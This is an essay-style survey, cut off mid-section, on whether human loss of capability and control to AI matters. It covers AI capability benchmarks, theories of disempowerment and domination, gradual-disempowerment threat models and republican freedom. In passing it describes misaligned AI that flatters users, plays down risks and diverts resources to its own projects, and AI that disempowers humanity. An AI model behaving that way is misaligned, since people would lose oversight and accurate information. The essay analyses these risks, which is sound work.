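# Does it matter if humans are no longer the most capable actors?

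## What it would mean for humans to stop being the most capable

Human primacy means that humans are both the most capable agents on Earth and the ones whose decisions determine its future. The two roles have gone together for so long that they can look like a single fact. People could plan, build and organise better than any other animal, and they decided which forests to clear and which species to farm. Artificial intelligence (AI) may separate these roles, or end both. AI systems outperform people in more fields each year, and companies, governments and individuals increasingly let them make choices that people used to make. Philosophers, computer scientists and the people who build the systems disagree about whether it would matter if humans lost both roles.

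People usually call what humans might lose "dominance", which muddles the dispute because the word covers four different things. Capability is how well an agent performs tasks. Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to live well is the capacity to find food, shelter, company and something worth doing. Control over the course of events is the ability to choose how things should go and make them go that way. An agent can lose any one of these and keep the others. Of the four, humans are most visibly losing capability.

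### How far AI had overtaken people by December 2026

In some fields, humans stopped being the most capable years ago. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), lists various games and the prediction of protein structure as areas where AI far exceeds people. By 2026, AI was also settling questions that had defeated mathematicians. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It also cites a reported formalisation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers.

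In physics too, Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, solved two open problems about black holes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, though the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe points out in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) that formalising a known proof is different from discovering one.

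Programming is less one-sided. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of its rivals but still below half. AI lags further in physical work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Fable 5.2 can steer a robot to unscrew a bottle cap or solve a puzzle cube. The model also scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, though Hinchcliffe cautions that skill in simulation is not the same as a fleet of working humanoids.

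The most informative measure for ordinary paid work is probably the Remote Labor Index. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the index, describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 reached 16.1% by the following July. Hinchcliffe relays Anthropic's November figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, a later model in the same line. That is about twice the score of the nearest rivals and sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. As Hinchcliffe stresses, this does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, since a job involves much more than a project with a written brief.

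The same model sometimes fails questions that most people answer in about a minute. Kelly and colleagues at Google assembled 544 of them, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in families of four close variants. Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% correctly on a single try. It scored 73.7% under a stricter standard, which gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each. In essentially every family, it got at least one of the sixteen answers right, so it mostly lacked consistency rather than the underlying ability. The best model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% under the stricter standard.

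These results don't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked the human raters to answer sixteen times. The test also favours humans, because it includes only questions that some model had failed and at least three in four people had answered correctly. Even so, a single human rater got 90.8% of the original questions right. There is firmer evidence that people and models are good at different things. Across categories of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People made mistakes most often on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy.

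The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls such a profile "jagged". It shows up in office work too. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judges them by the standard it expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. Humans are unlikely to stop being the most capable all at once. They have already been surpassed in parts of mathematics and in most board games, are losing ground quickly in freelance work, and remain competitive in some simple perceptual tasks.

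### Power over people, and the power to live well

None of those scores is enough to determine who has power over whom. Bales asks what it would mean for AI to disempower humanity, starting from two senses of "power" that political philosophers distinguish.

Power-over is the ability to get someone to act as they otherwise would not. Being under someone else's power need not disempower you. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides the training regime and who plays in which position, and so has great power over the team. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the position to sharpen their skills and advance their careers, so the coach does not disempower them. Only illegitimate power-over disempowers people, and Bales calls it domination. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it depends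 partly on whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. On this definition, which draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, domination can exist even if the power is never exercised.

Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, most importantly here to build a flourishing life. Bales calls the loss of this capacity incapacitation. AI systems would incapacitate people by leaving them unable to secure food and shelter, form friendships or find meaning in what they do.

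Disenfranchisement, the remaining form, happens to humanity as a whole. Humans are disenfranchised to the extent that they lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales counts influence by any human, so humanity would not be disenfranchised under a single human tyrant, even though almost everyone would have as little say as if a machine were in charge. People who fear disenfranchisement by AI often seem to be worried about losing a more democratic kind of influence, which Bales's definition does not capture.

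Bales argues that human disempowerment does not follow from AI's growing abilities alone. The argument that it does follow assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so humans will lose power as AI systems gain it. This assumption is true of domination, which always has a victim, but false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and everyone else gets healthier. The power that people expect AI systems to seek, such as money, technology and resources, is power-to in the first instance, so the argument confuses two senses of "power". Humans might still be disempowered in other ways. Some resources are scarce enough that one party's gain is another's loss, and an agent with enough power-to could use it to acquire power over people.

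### What control is

"Control" also needs a careful definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even extensive writing on how humans might lose control of AI seldom explains what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to "set and get goals", which means choosing aims one could plausibly attain and then attaining them reliably.

Under these conditions, someone who aims to win the lottery is not in control even if they win, because luck is not reliable. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it would happen anyway. Influence over one's surroundings is not enough either. In one of their examples, a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. To achieve its goals, an agent must also be able to revise them, sense what is happening, decide and intervene. It needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and it has to keep the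 parts of its operation working toward roughly the same ends.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. If the directors of a haulage firm no longer understand how its software plans routes, they have lost control of routing, but they may keep full control over what the firm is for and whether it stays in business. A driver for the same firm may arrange every detail of the cab to taste but have no influence on whether the directors sell the company. The question of whether humans have lost control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans and control of what.

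This lines up fairly well with two of Bales's categories. Incapacitation resembles individuals losing control over their own lives, and disenfranchisement resembles humanity losing control at the highest level. Domination fits less well. A servant with an indulgent master may set goals and achieve them for years, and so seem to be in control, even though this depends on the master's continued goodwill. One could reply that the servant's success is not reliable. But if the master never stops being indulgent, it is hard to see in what sense the success is unreliable, and people who object to domination object to it even then.

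The definition also implies that humans can lose control without AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges can no longer reliably achieve their aims, but nobody else has gained control. This can happen with systems far short of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields.

### Four cases

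The strongest chess programs can beat every human, but they don't govern anyone or control who switches them on or what happens after a game. Losing to them may affect how much people enjoy chess, but in chess humans have lost first place in ability and nothing else on the list.

An elected health minister typically knows less medicine than the department's doctors and less statistics than its statisticians, but still directs them. The experts accept this because voters gave the minister that authority. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the minister sets the goals and the experts are part of the means of reaching them. So the less capable can control the more capable, at least among humans and with institutions to support them. But if only the experts can tell whether a policy is working, the minister may keep approving policies long after losing the ability to direct the department.

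A well-kept dog has food, a vet and affection, but it cannot obtain any of these for itself. Its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and perhaps when it dies. The dog may be perfectly content, yet by Bales's definition it is about as incapacitated as a creature can be, which shows that living well differs from having the power to live well. Whether it is also dominated depends on a question that Allen's work leaves open. On a stricter view, power over another is domination unless the holder uses it for the other's benefit. On a looser view, it is not domination as long as the other does in fact benefit. A guard dog whose owner feeds it well because healthy dogs guard better is dominated on the stricter view but not on the looser one. Bales favours the stricter view, and would weigh the harm of domination against the benefits that came with it.

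Imagine a society in which AI systems run the economy, the courts and foreign policy, and run them well. Its people have enough to eat and nothing to fear. Unlike the dog, they manage their own days: they choose their work, marry or don't, raise children and write novels. But their votes, strikes and petitions never change any large decision. Because they have lost control only at the top level, they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. If the systems could override their private choices at will, they are also dominated. If something is wrong in this society, it must be something other than hunger or fear.

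### The question, stated exactly

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of value. Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about, like money, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake, like happiness. Many things have both. Friends are useful in a crisis, but most people would still want them if they knew no crisis would ever come. That suggests we can test for final value by imagining the thing gone but its effects unchanged, and asking whether anything of value is missing.

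To apply the test to human primacy, suppose that everyone's welfare were permanently guaranteed. Would anything be lost if humans were no longer the most capable agents, or no longer decided what happens? "Welfare" here has to mean health, security, pleasure, company and absorbing activity. If it also included a say in how the world goes, the guarantee would preserve what the test is supposed to remove. The two losses need separate answers, since a person might not mind losing first place in ability but mind very much about losing the power to decide.

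No one can offer such a guarantee today, and a person who thinks that nothing would be lost under it may still have excellent reasons to insist on human control without it. The guarantee is only a device for finding out what the objection to losing primacy rests on. Bales's paper largely avoids this evaluative question, with the remark that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a public losing democratic control of one. Other writers have taken it up, and their answers fall into five broad positions:

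- Human control matters because human welfare depends on it, and would lose its point if the guarantee were real.
- To live under a superior power is a loss of freedom in itself, however kindly that power behaves.
- It does not matter who decides, provided that the decisions are good.
- It would be good, or at least acceptable, for more capable AI to replace humanity, a view known as successionism.
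- Humans may give special weight to humans simply because they are human, whatever an impartial observer would prefer.

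## The view that human control matters because human welfare depends on it

Most people who fear losing control to AI are afraid that they might end up poor, hungry or dead. On this view, humans' superior ability, and the power to decide that has come with it, are worth keeping only as safeguards for human welfare. So many people live fairly long and comfortable lives partly because, for thousands of years, no other agent has been able to push humans aside.

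Supporters of this view have to show that human control protects people. An older argument is based on what humans have done to other species, and a more recent one on why governments and companies treat people as well as they do.

### The second-species argument

Gorillas now live where people let them. People took their forests for timber and farmland, mostly without any ill will toward gorillas, and the gorillas couldn't stop them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

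Katja Grace and two colleagues set out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster:

1. Humans get their way against other animals, for instance over the use of land, because humans have greater cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" with greater cognitive abilities than humans appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
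3. AI will be that species.

Step 2 contains two claims, that the more intelligent party gains power and that everyone else then fares badly. Both are true of gorillas. Humans also have power over pet dogs, but many of those dogs live well, because how the weaker party fares depends on what the stronger one wants.

The counterarguments that AI Impacts lists mostly concern the link between intelligence and power. Elephants, for example, are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense, so a gap in intelligence isn't enough to produce dominance. But elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, and the argument is about what happens when two parties do.

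Calculators are better at arithmetic than any human, but this gives them no power over people. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify which abilities matter. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points to the kinds of task through which humans maintain their control. These presumably include planning, persuading people and organising them in large numbers. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, it could be far better than people at mathematics for years before it was better at all of these tasks.

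The objection from culture is harder to answer. Humans may owe their position to culture rather than individual brainpower. They took over the planet by talking to one another and storing what they learned in customs, books and tools, and people with brains much like today's lived for many thousands of years without farms or cities. If culture made the difference, AI would have to outdo human civilisation, which is much harder than outdoing the cleverest human. But developers train AI systems on a large part of what humans have written down, so these systems don't start from nothing as early humans did. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a system at once. The main thing AI systems lack is a place in human institutions, such as a bank account or a seat on the board, which people can grant or withhold.

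Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the gorilla comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they criticise both utopian and dystopian writers for treating AI as something like a separate species, and suggest thinking of it as a technology like electricity. The comparison does fail in one obvious way, since gorillas had no part in designing humans, whereas people decide what AI systems to build and what to use them for.

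The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the species argument as a two-sentence explanation of AI risk, but calls it "very far from airtight logic". More careful versions add premises. Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses four: (1) it is practically possible to build AI that could disempower humanity by 2100; (2) because of incentives and poor coordination, someone will build it; (3) alignment is difficult and many developers may build powerful AI, so some of it will be misaligned; and (4) disempowering humanity would be useful for achieving a wide range of misaligned goals. Anyone who expects developers to solve alignment can reject the third premise, and with it the argument. But the people who proposed the idea of gradual disempowerment say it could happen even if developers solve alignment.

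### Why societies look after people

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by observing that these systems serve people fairly well, though they don't mean that the systems are just. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its summary of the argument, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, that economies and governments also produce wars and pollution. On balance, though, people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

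Kulveit and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of control. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately push a system in some direction. The researchers' conference paper on the same argument gives voting and consumer choice as examples. People have implicit control, without any deliberate push, when the system can't run without them. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and some may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd.

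In the economy, the two kinds of control support each other. A shipyard that needs welders has to pay them enough to live on, and it benefits if they are healthy and well trained. The welders spend their wages, so other companies make things that welders want. If a machine can weld more cheaply, the shipyard gains by buying it, and rival yards must do the same or lose orders. The welders can still choose between shops, but they have less to spend, so producers respond less to what they want. This may begin well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which might win by being more efficient even if their output fits human values less well.

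Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. The researcher Tom Davidson, who criticizes the overall argument, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). A group whose beliefs led its members to starve or stop working would not have lasted, so the surviving cultures were ones that kept people alive and productive. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt far more destructive beliefs and still function. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and so help shape what they want.

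States need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the legal system. AI could eventually replace them in all three roles, without any AI system deceiving anyone. In a scenario described by 80,000 Hours, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI do better than their competitors, who then copy them. Later, a board that overrules its AI's strategy sees the share price collapse, and officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

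### A state that stops needing its taxpayers

An invented example shows how a government's incentives could change. A country called Calder collects 100 billion crowns a year, mostly from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Calder still collects 100 billion crowns a year, but most of it comes from AI companies.

The finance minister is considering two programmes that each cost 5 billion a year. Better schools would raise revenue from workers by 10%, and new power stations for data centres would raise revenue from AI companies by 10%. The minister also has to think about strikes.

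| Invented figures, in billions of crowns a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending | 80 | 15 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 10 | 75 |
| Other revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Net return on the schools | +3 | −3.5 |
| Net return on the power stations | −4 | +2.5 |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers strike for three months | 10 | about 1.9 |

In general, a programme that costs *c* and raises revenue from workers by a fraction *g* pays for itself when *g* × *W* is greater than *c*, where *W* is the revenue from workers. Here *c*/*g* is 5/0.1, so the schools stop paying for themselves once workers contribute less than 50 billion. The ministry's calculation gives a different result because workers contribute less revenue, even though its officials are no crueller than before. A strike would also now cost less than a fiftieth of the budget, compared with a tenth before.

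The example leaves out elections, a large omission. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, many of whom pay little tax, partly because pensioners vote. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Calder has lost most of the financial motive, so its citizens' welfare depends on how well the political motive protects them by itself.

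Drago and Laine look for evidence in rentier states, countries whose governments are funded largely by a resource such as oil instead of by taxes on what their citizens produce. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, taxes on companies in 2022 made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Some of these states treat their citizens terribly and others treat them well. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore goes too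 far when it lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway has put over $300,000 per citizen into a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not.

That is encouraging for countries that will already be democracies when the AI revenue arrives. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic because an oil state still needs people to run its army and its offices, whereas AI could replace those people too. They also expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt less of a threat. Eibl and Hertog argue that the threat of revolt pushed some Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. The history of oil states suggests that people whose money the government doesn't need depend heavily on being able to make trouble,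 though it doesn't show that governments abandon them.

### How losses spread and become permanent

The economy, culture and the state can normally correct one another. Workers whose wages fall can elect a government that taxes their employers, and citizens with a bad government can strike, or read newspapers that criticise it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all three checks at once, with each loss speeding up the others. In Calder, a few AI companies now provide most of the government's revenue, so ministers listen when these companies lobby against regulation. The same companies may run the services through which voters learn about the issue. If voters come to believe that handing more decisions to AI is modern good sense, politicians will have even less reason to resist.

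People can depend on AI without being permanently disempowered, just as most people in cities can depend on farmers they have never met. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. People who lose influence might be unable to regain it, partly because they would be out of practice at making decisions. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes a chain in which people delegate decisions to AI because it is faster, get worse at making those decisions themselves, and so find it harder to take them back.

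In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make such losses measurable. Their model, published by the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing among themselves. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

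In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If three members are people and two are AI systems, one of the ten consists entirely of people and none consists entirely of AI systems. Replacing only one more person with an AI system reverses this. The three AI systems can then decide any question among themselves, while the two remaining people can decide nothing without at least one AI system's vote.

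People can also lose influence while keeping every seat on a committee. If software picks which three of two hundred building sites the committee sees, it has already made most of the decision. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and they suggest monitoring how close a society is to that point. The model is useful for noticing that people have less say, but it can't establish that they will be worse off, as the welfare argument requires. Whether they will be depends on what the new decision-makers do.

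### Ownership and law

If AI did all the work, someone would still own the AI. Davidson argues that people would stop earning wages but would receive the income from capital, which capable AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems began to earn wages, governments could take more than half of that income in tax and give it to humans. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that such a tax might do less damage than a tax on people, because people may work less when they keep less of their pay, whereas an AI system may have no use for leisure. Humans would also still elect representatives and regulate AI.

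*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives some idea of how much taxes might achieve. In the simulated country, the government raised the most revenue by combining taxes on AI and robots with a wealth tax and a policy of keeping computing infrastructure in the country. Even then, foreigners owned about half of the stock. Paying the revenue out to citizens reduced inequality the most but built up no public savings, while putting it in a national fund gave the public a lasting stake but did less to reduce inequality in the near term.

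All these schemes work only if the state keeps enforcing them. Today, a person who loses their savings can usually go back to work. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or public payments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops honouring their claim, and by then the state may have little need of them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore urges governments to tax AI early, while they still have a reason to care about the people who would benefit. Legal title can also survive long after real power has gone. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King doesn't set tax rates. English kings lost that power through civil war and revolution, however, so their case is a poor model for a loss that nobody notices.

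Davidson concedes that a small fraction of humans would own most of the capital, but he disputes that all humans would lose power. He thinks extreme concentration of power in a few human hands is much more likely. This distinction matters a great deal for disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, which humanity escapes as long as any human has influence. It matters less for welfare, because people who are no longer needed are in much the same danger whether AI or a few rich owners hold power.

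### AI that argues for people

Perhaps AI itself could protect people. Davidson imagines that everyone has an AI system that represents their political interests and tells them the truth. Heads of government and company bosses would also have such advisers, so they would learn of their own coming disempowerment in time to stop it, and there are few enough of them that they could probably coordinate. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which developers solve alignment and all humans still lose power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem.

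How much alignment protects human welfare depends heavily on whom the AI is aligned with. If a tax authority's AI faithfully serves the tax authority, and a company's AI serves the company, perfect alignment would make these institutions more effective, but they wouldn't treat people they don't need any better. A personal AI representative could object on its owner's behalf, but lawyers get results partly because courts have to listen to them, and institutions might not have to listen to an AI representative. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their possible remedies, provided the delegates stay competitive with other AI.

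Davidson also tries to build the best case against his own position, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies competing for customers, many of whom prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. These customers come to think it is fine for AI to spend a growing share of resources on its own projects, even worthless ones. Some people still insist on truthful AI, but they start fewer companies and control less each year. No AI system in this story seeks power. Davidson says the story requires somewhat misaligned AI, but it also requires people to choose that AI when they could have had better. That seems possible, given what people already choose to watch and eat, but it is far from enough to show that everyone would choose this way until it was too late.

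### Whether humanity ever had control

Another objection is that humanity can't lose control of its future because it never had any. No one planned the Industrial Revolution or the world wars. Humanity as a whole has rarely been in control by Chin and colleagues' demanding definition. Most individuals have had even less influence on events, and large bureaucracies and companies frustrated people's wishes long before AI.

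This objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity steers its own course. It does little damage to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which needs only the weaker claim that social systems have served people reasonably well on the whole. In fact, the objection draws attention to how being useful has protected people who had almost no control. Even quite terrible governments have mostly kept the bulk of their populations alive, since they needed workers and soldiers. If AI makes people less useful, they lose a protection that worked even where votes and rights did not exist.

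It follows that being the most capable was never quite what protected people either. Medieval peasants were less educated than their lords and had far less power, but the lords depended on them for food. This protection lasts only while there is no cheaper replacement for people, and a machine can be a cheaper replacement without surpassing the best humans at anything.

### Institutions and resistance

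Capability may also matter less than the gradual disempowerment argument assumes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of this transformation more than AI's capabilities will. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. They see institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform.

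*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes several parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier case, including the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. But even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, that would not rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions themselves change when they need people less, so institutions could delay each step and still end up serving people less well. A slower pace does give people time to notice and respond. Davidson similarly says that people will understand the problem better once it has begun, and could leave much of the work until then. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much leverage people still have by then.

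Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people will use their leverage. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, but societies usually resist when large numbers of people see their livelihoods threatened. People may also act on what they expect, as customers do when they ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a break in the course of society that anticipation of advanced AI could cause before the AI arrives.

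This is a gap in the argument, and it makes a smooth decline less likely. It is less clear whether it makes a good outcome more likely. A violent backlash could be terrible for human welfare, and any backlash has to be well timed to succeed. In Calder, a general strike would have frightened the government in the early years, when most workers probably saw no reason to hold one.

### If welfare could be secured some other way

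On the instrumental view, if everyone's welfare were permanently guaranteed, humans would lose nothing of value by falling behind AI in ability or by letting it make the decisions. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, likewise allows that people could plan for a future they don't control and have it turn out well for them, but thinks this would be extremely hard, and harder still if they lost control by accident. Both are discussing how likely such a future is to go well, and neither treats the loss of control as enough to make it bad.

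The view can even support giving up human control. Davidson describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI. Someone who values control only for the sake of welfare would have to agree, given good enough evidence that AI would govern better. If AI-run health ministries reliably saved more lives than human-run ones, keeping a human minister would lead to more deaths, and this view would offer no reason to accept them. Many people who defend human control on safety grounds would probably still hesitate to replace the minister. If so, they value being in charge for some reason besides the protection it gives them.

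## The view that living under a superior power is a loss of freedom in itself

People might want to stay in charge for the sake of freedom as well as safety. A slave with a kind master may go years without hearing an order and live more comfortably than many free labourers, but most people would still say the slave is unfree. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which looks back to ancient Rome, say this is because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave could do nothing about it. If they are right, an AI-run health ministry could save more lives than a human-run one and still leave people less free.

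### Pettit's account of freedom

Philip Pettit, whose work Bales draws on in defining domination, thinks you are free only if nobody could stop you at will from doing what you choose. Many philosophers instead think of freedom as non-interference, which requires only that nobody actually stops you. By that standard, the slave of a permanently indulgent master is free. Pettit disagrees, comparing the slave to a horse whose rider lets it wander but keeps hold of the reins.

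According to Pettit's 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) counts threats, penalties and lies about someone's options as interference, as well as force. Domination comes in degrees, so an employer who sets the holiday rota dominates the staff less than one who also owns their houses.

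In Pettit's early work, interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. Pettit later replaced the word with "uncontrolled". Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains the idea with the case of a drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and asks the friend to return it only with a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return it that evening, this is interference but not domination, because the drinker set the terms. If the friend kept the key for the drinker's own good, whatever the terms, this would be domination.

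Republicans can accept a state that constantly interferes with people, for example by collecting taxes and jailing thieves, because it doesn't dominate them if they control it. For Pettit, that requires citizens to have an equal share of influence over the government and to be ready to resist if it stops responding to them. They must be able to contest its decisions in public debate, in court and at elections, and to overthrow it as a last resort. Being able to petition a king isn't enough, because he is still an arbitrary ruler if he can ignore every petition.

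No one can have total protection from everyone else, so republicans need to say how much is enough. Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough guide. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference. A Victorian wife with a gentle husband would have failed the test, because law and custom allowed him to restrain her if his mood changed.

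Republicans disagree about why domination is bad. Lovett and Pettit say that the usual reasons concern people's well-being, but that Kantian republicans such as Rainer Forst think people have a right not to be dominated, whatever the effect on their well-being. The difference matters if everyone's welfare is guaranteed. If domination is bad mainly because it makes people anxious and servile, a guarantee that they trusted would remove much of the harm, but on Forst's view the wrong would remain. The basis of the guarantee also matters, because if it depends on an AI's goodwill, people live well only with the AI's permission, which is what republicans object to in the case of the slave.

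### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that he would like to be the family pet and have someone take care of him all the time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that this would be a disaster, even with the kindest of owners. In 2023 Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to "friendly AI", meaning AI that is well disposed towards humans. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out Sparrow's argument in premises. Reworded and condensed, it runs:

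1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Anyone who wants freedom has reason not to want a dominator of any kind.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

If the argument works, nobody needs to calculate the odds that superintelligence will be friendly. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely, but they would stay home if the best possible outcome was a hijacking that everyone survived.

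One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for us. Sparrow replies that a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. The AI could perhaps ask people what they wanted and carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this but thinks listening isn't enough. Power must be "hostage to reason", so that rulers who fail to convince people lose it. Citizens could not overthrow a superintelligence, as they can a government, if it outwitted every attempt to limit its power. Even if it consulted the public about every hospital closure, it would still make the final decision.

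Another proposal is to build an AI that cannot want to harm us. Sparrow argues that an AI that merely never will want to harm us would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it did want to. He accepts that an AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free, but doubts that anyone could build it. A machine with such limits on its desires might not be an agent at all, and so not truly intelligent. Humans probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence. If they did but got the AI's goals slightly wrong, they would be unable to correct the mistake.

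The doubt about agency is weak. As Luck points out, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and this doesn't make them less than agents. Pettit's theory also leaves room for limits of this kind, since, as Simpson notes, Pettit accepts an internal check on someone's power if it is disabling, as a phobia is.

An AI that cannot want to harm people may still want to interfere with them. It might ban mountaineering or break up an unhappy marriage, for the good of everyone involved. To leave people free, the AI would have to be unable to override choices that are properly theirs, and people would need a way to correct it when it misjudged which choices those were. Such an AI would presumably be harder to build than one that is merely friendly.

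Sparrow also argues that humans would fail the eyeball test, because they could not be a superintelligence's equals and would have to keep it happy, much as dogs do with us. The need to keep it happy is the better reason, because the test requires people to have equal protection, which doesn't depend on equal ability. A patient can look a far cleverer surgeon in the eye because the surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent.

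### Luck's reply

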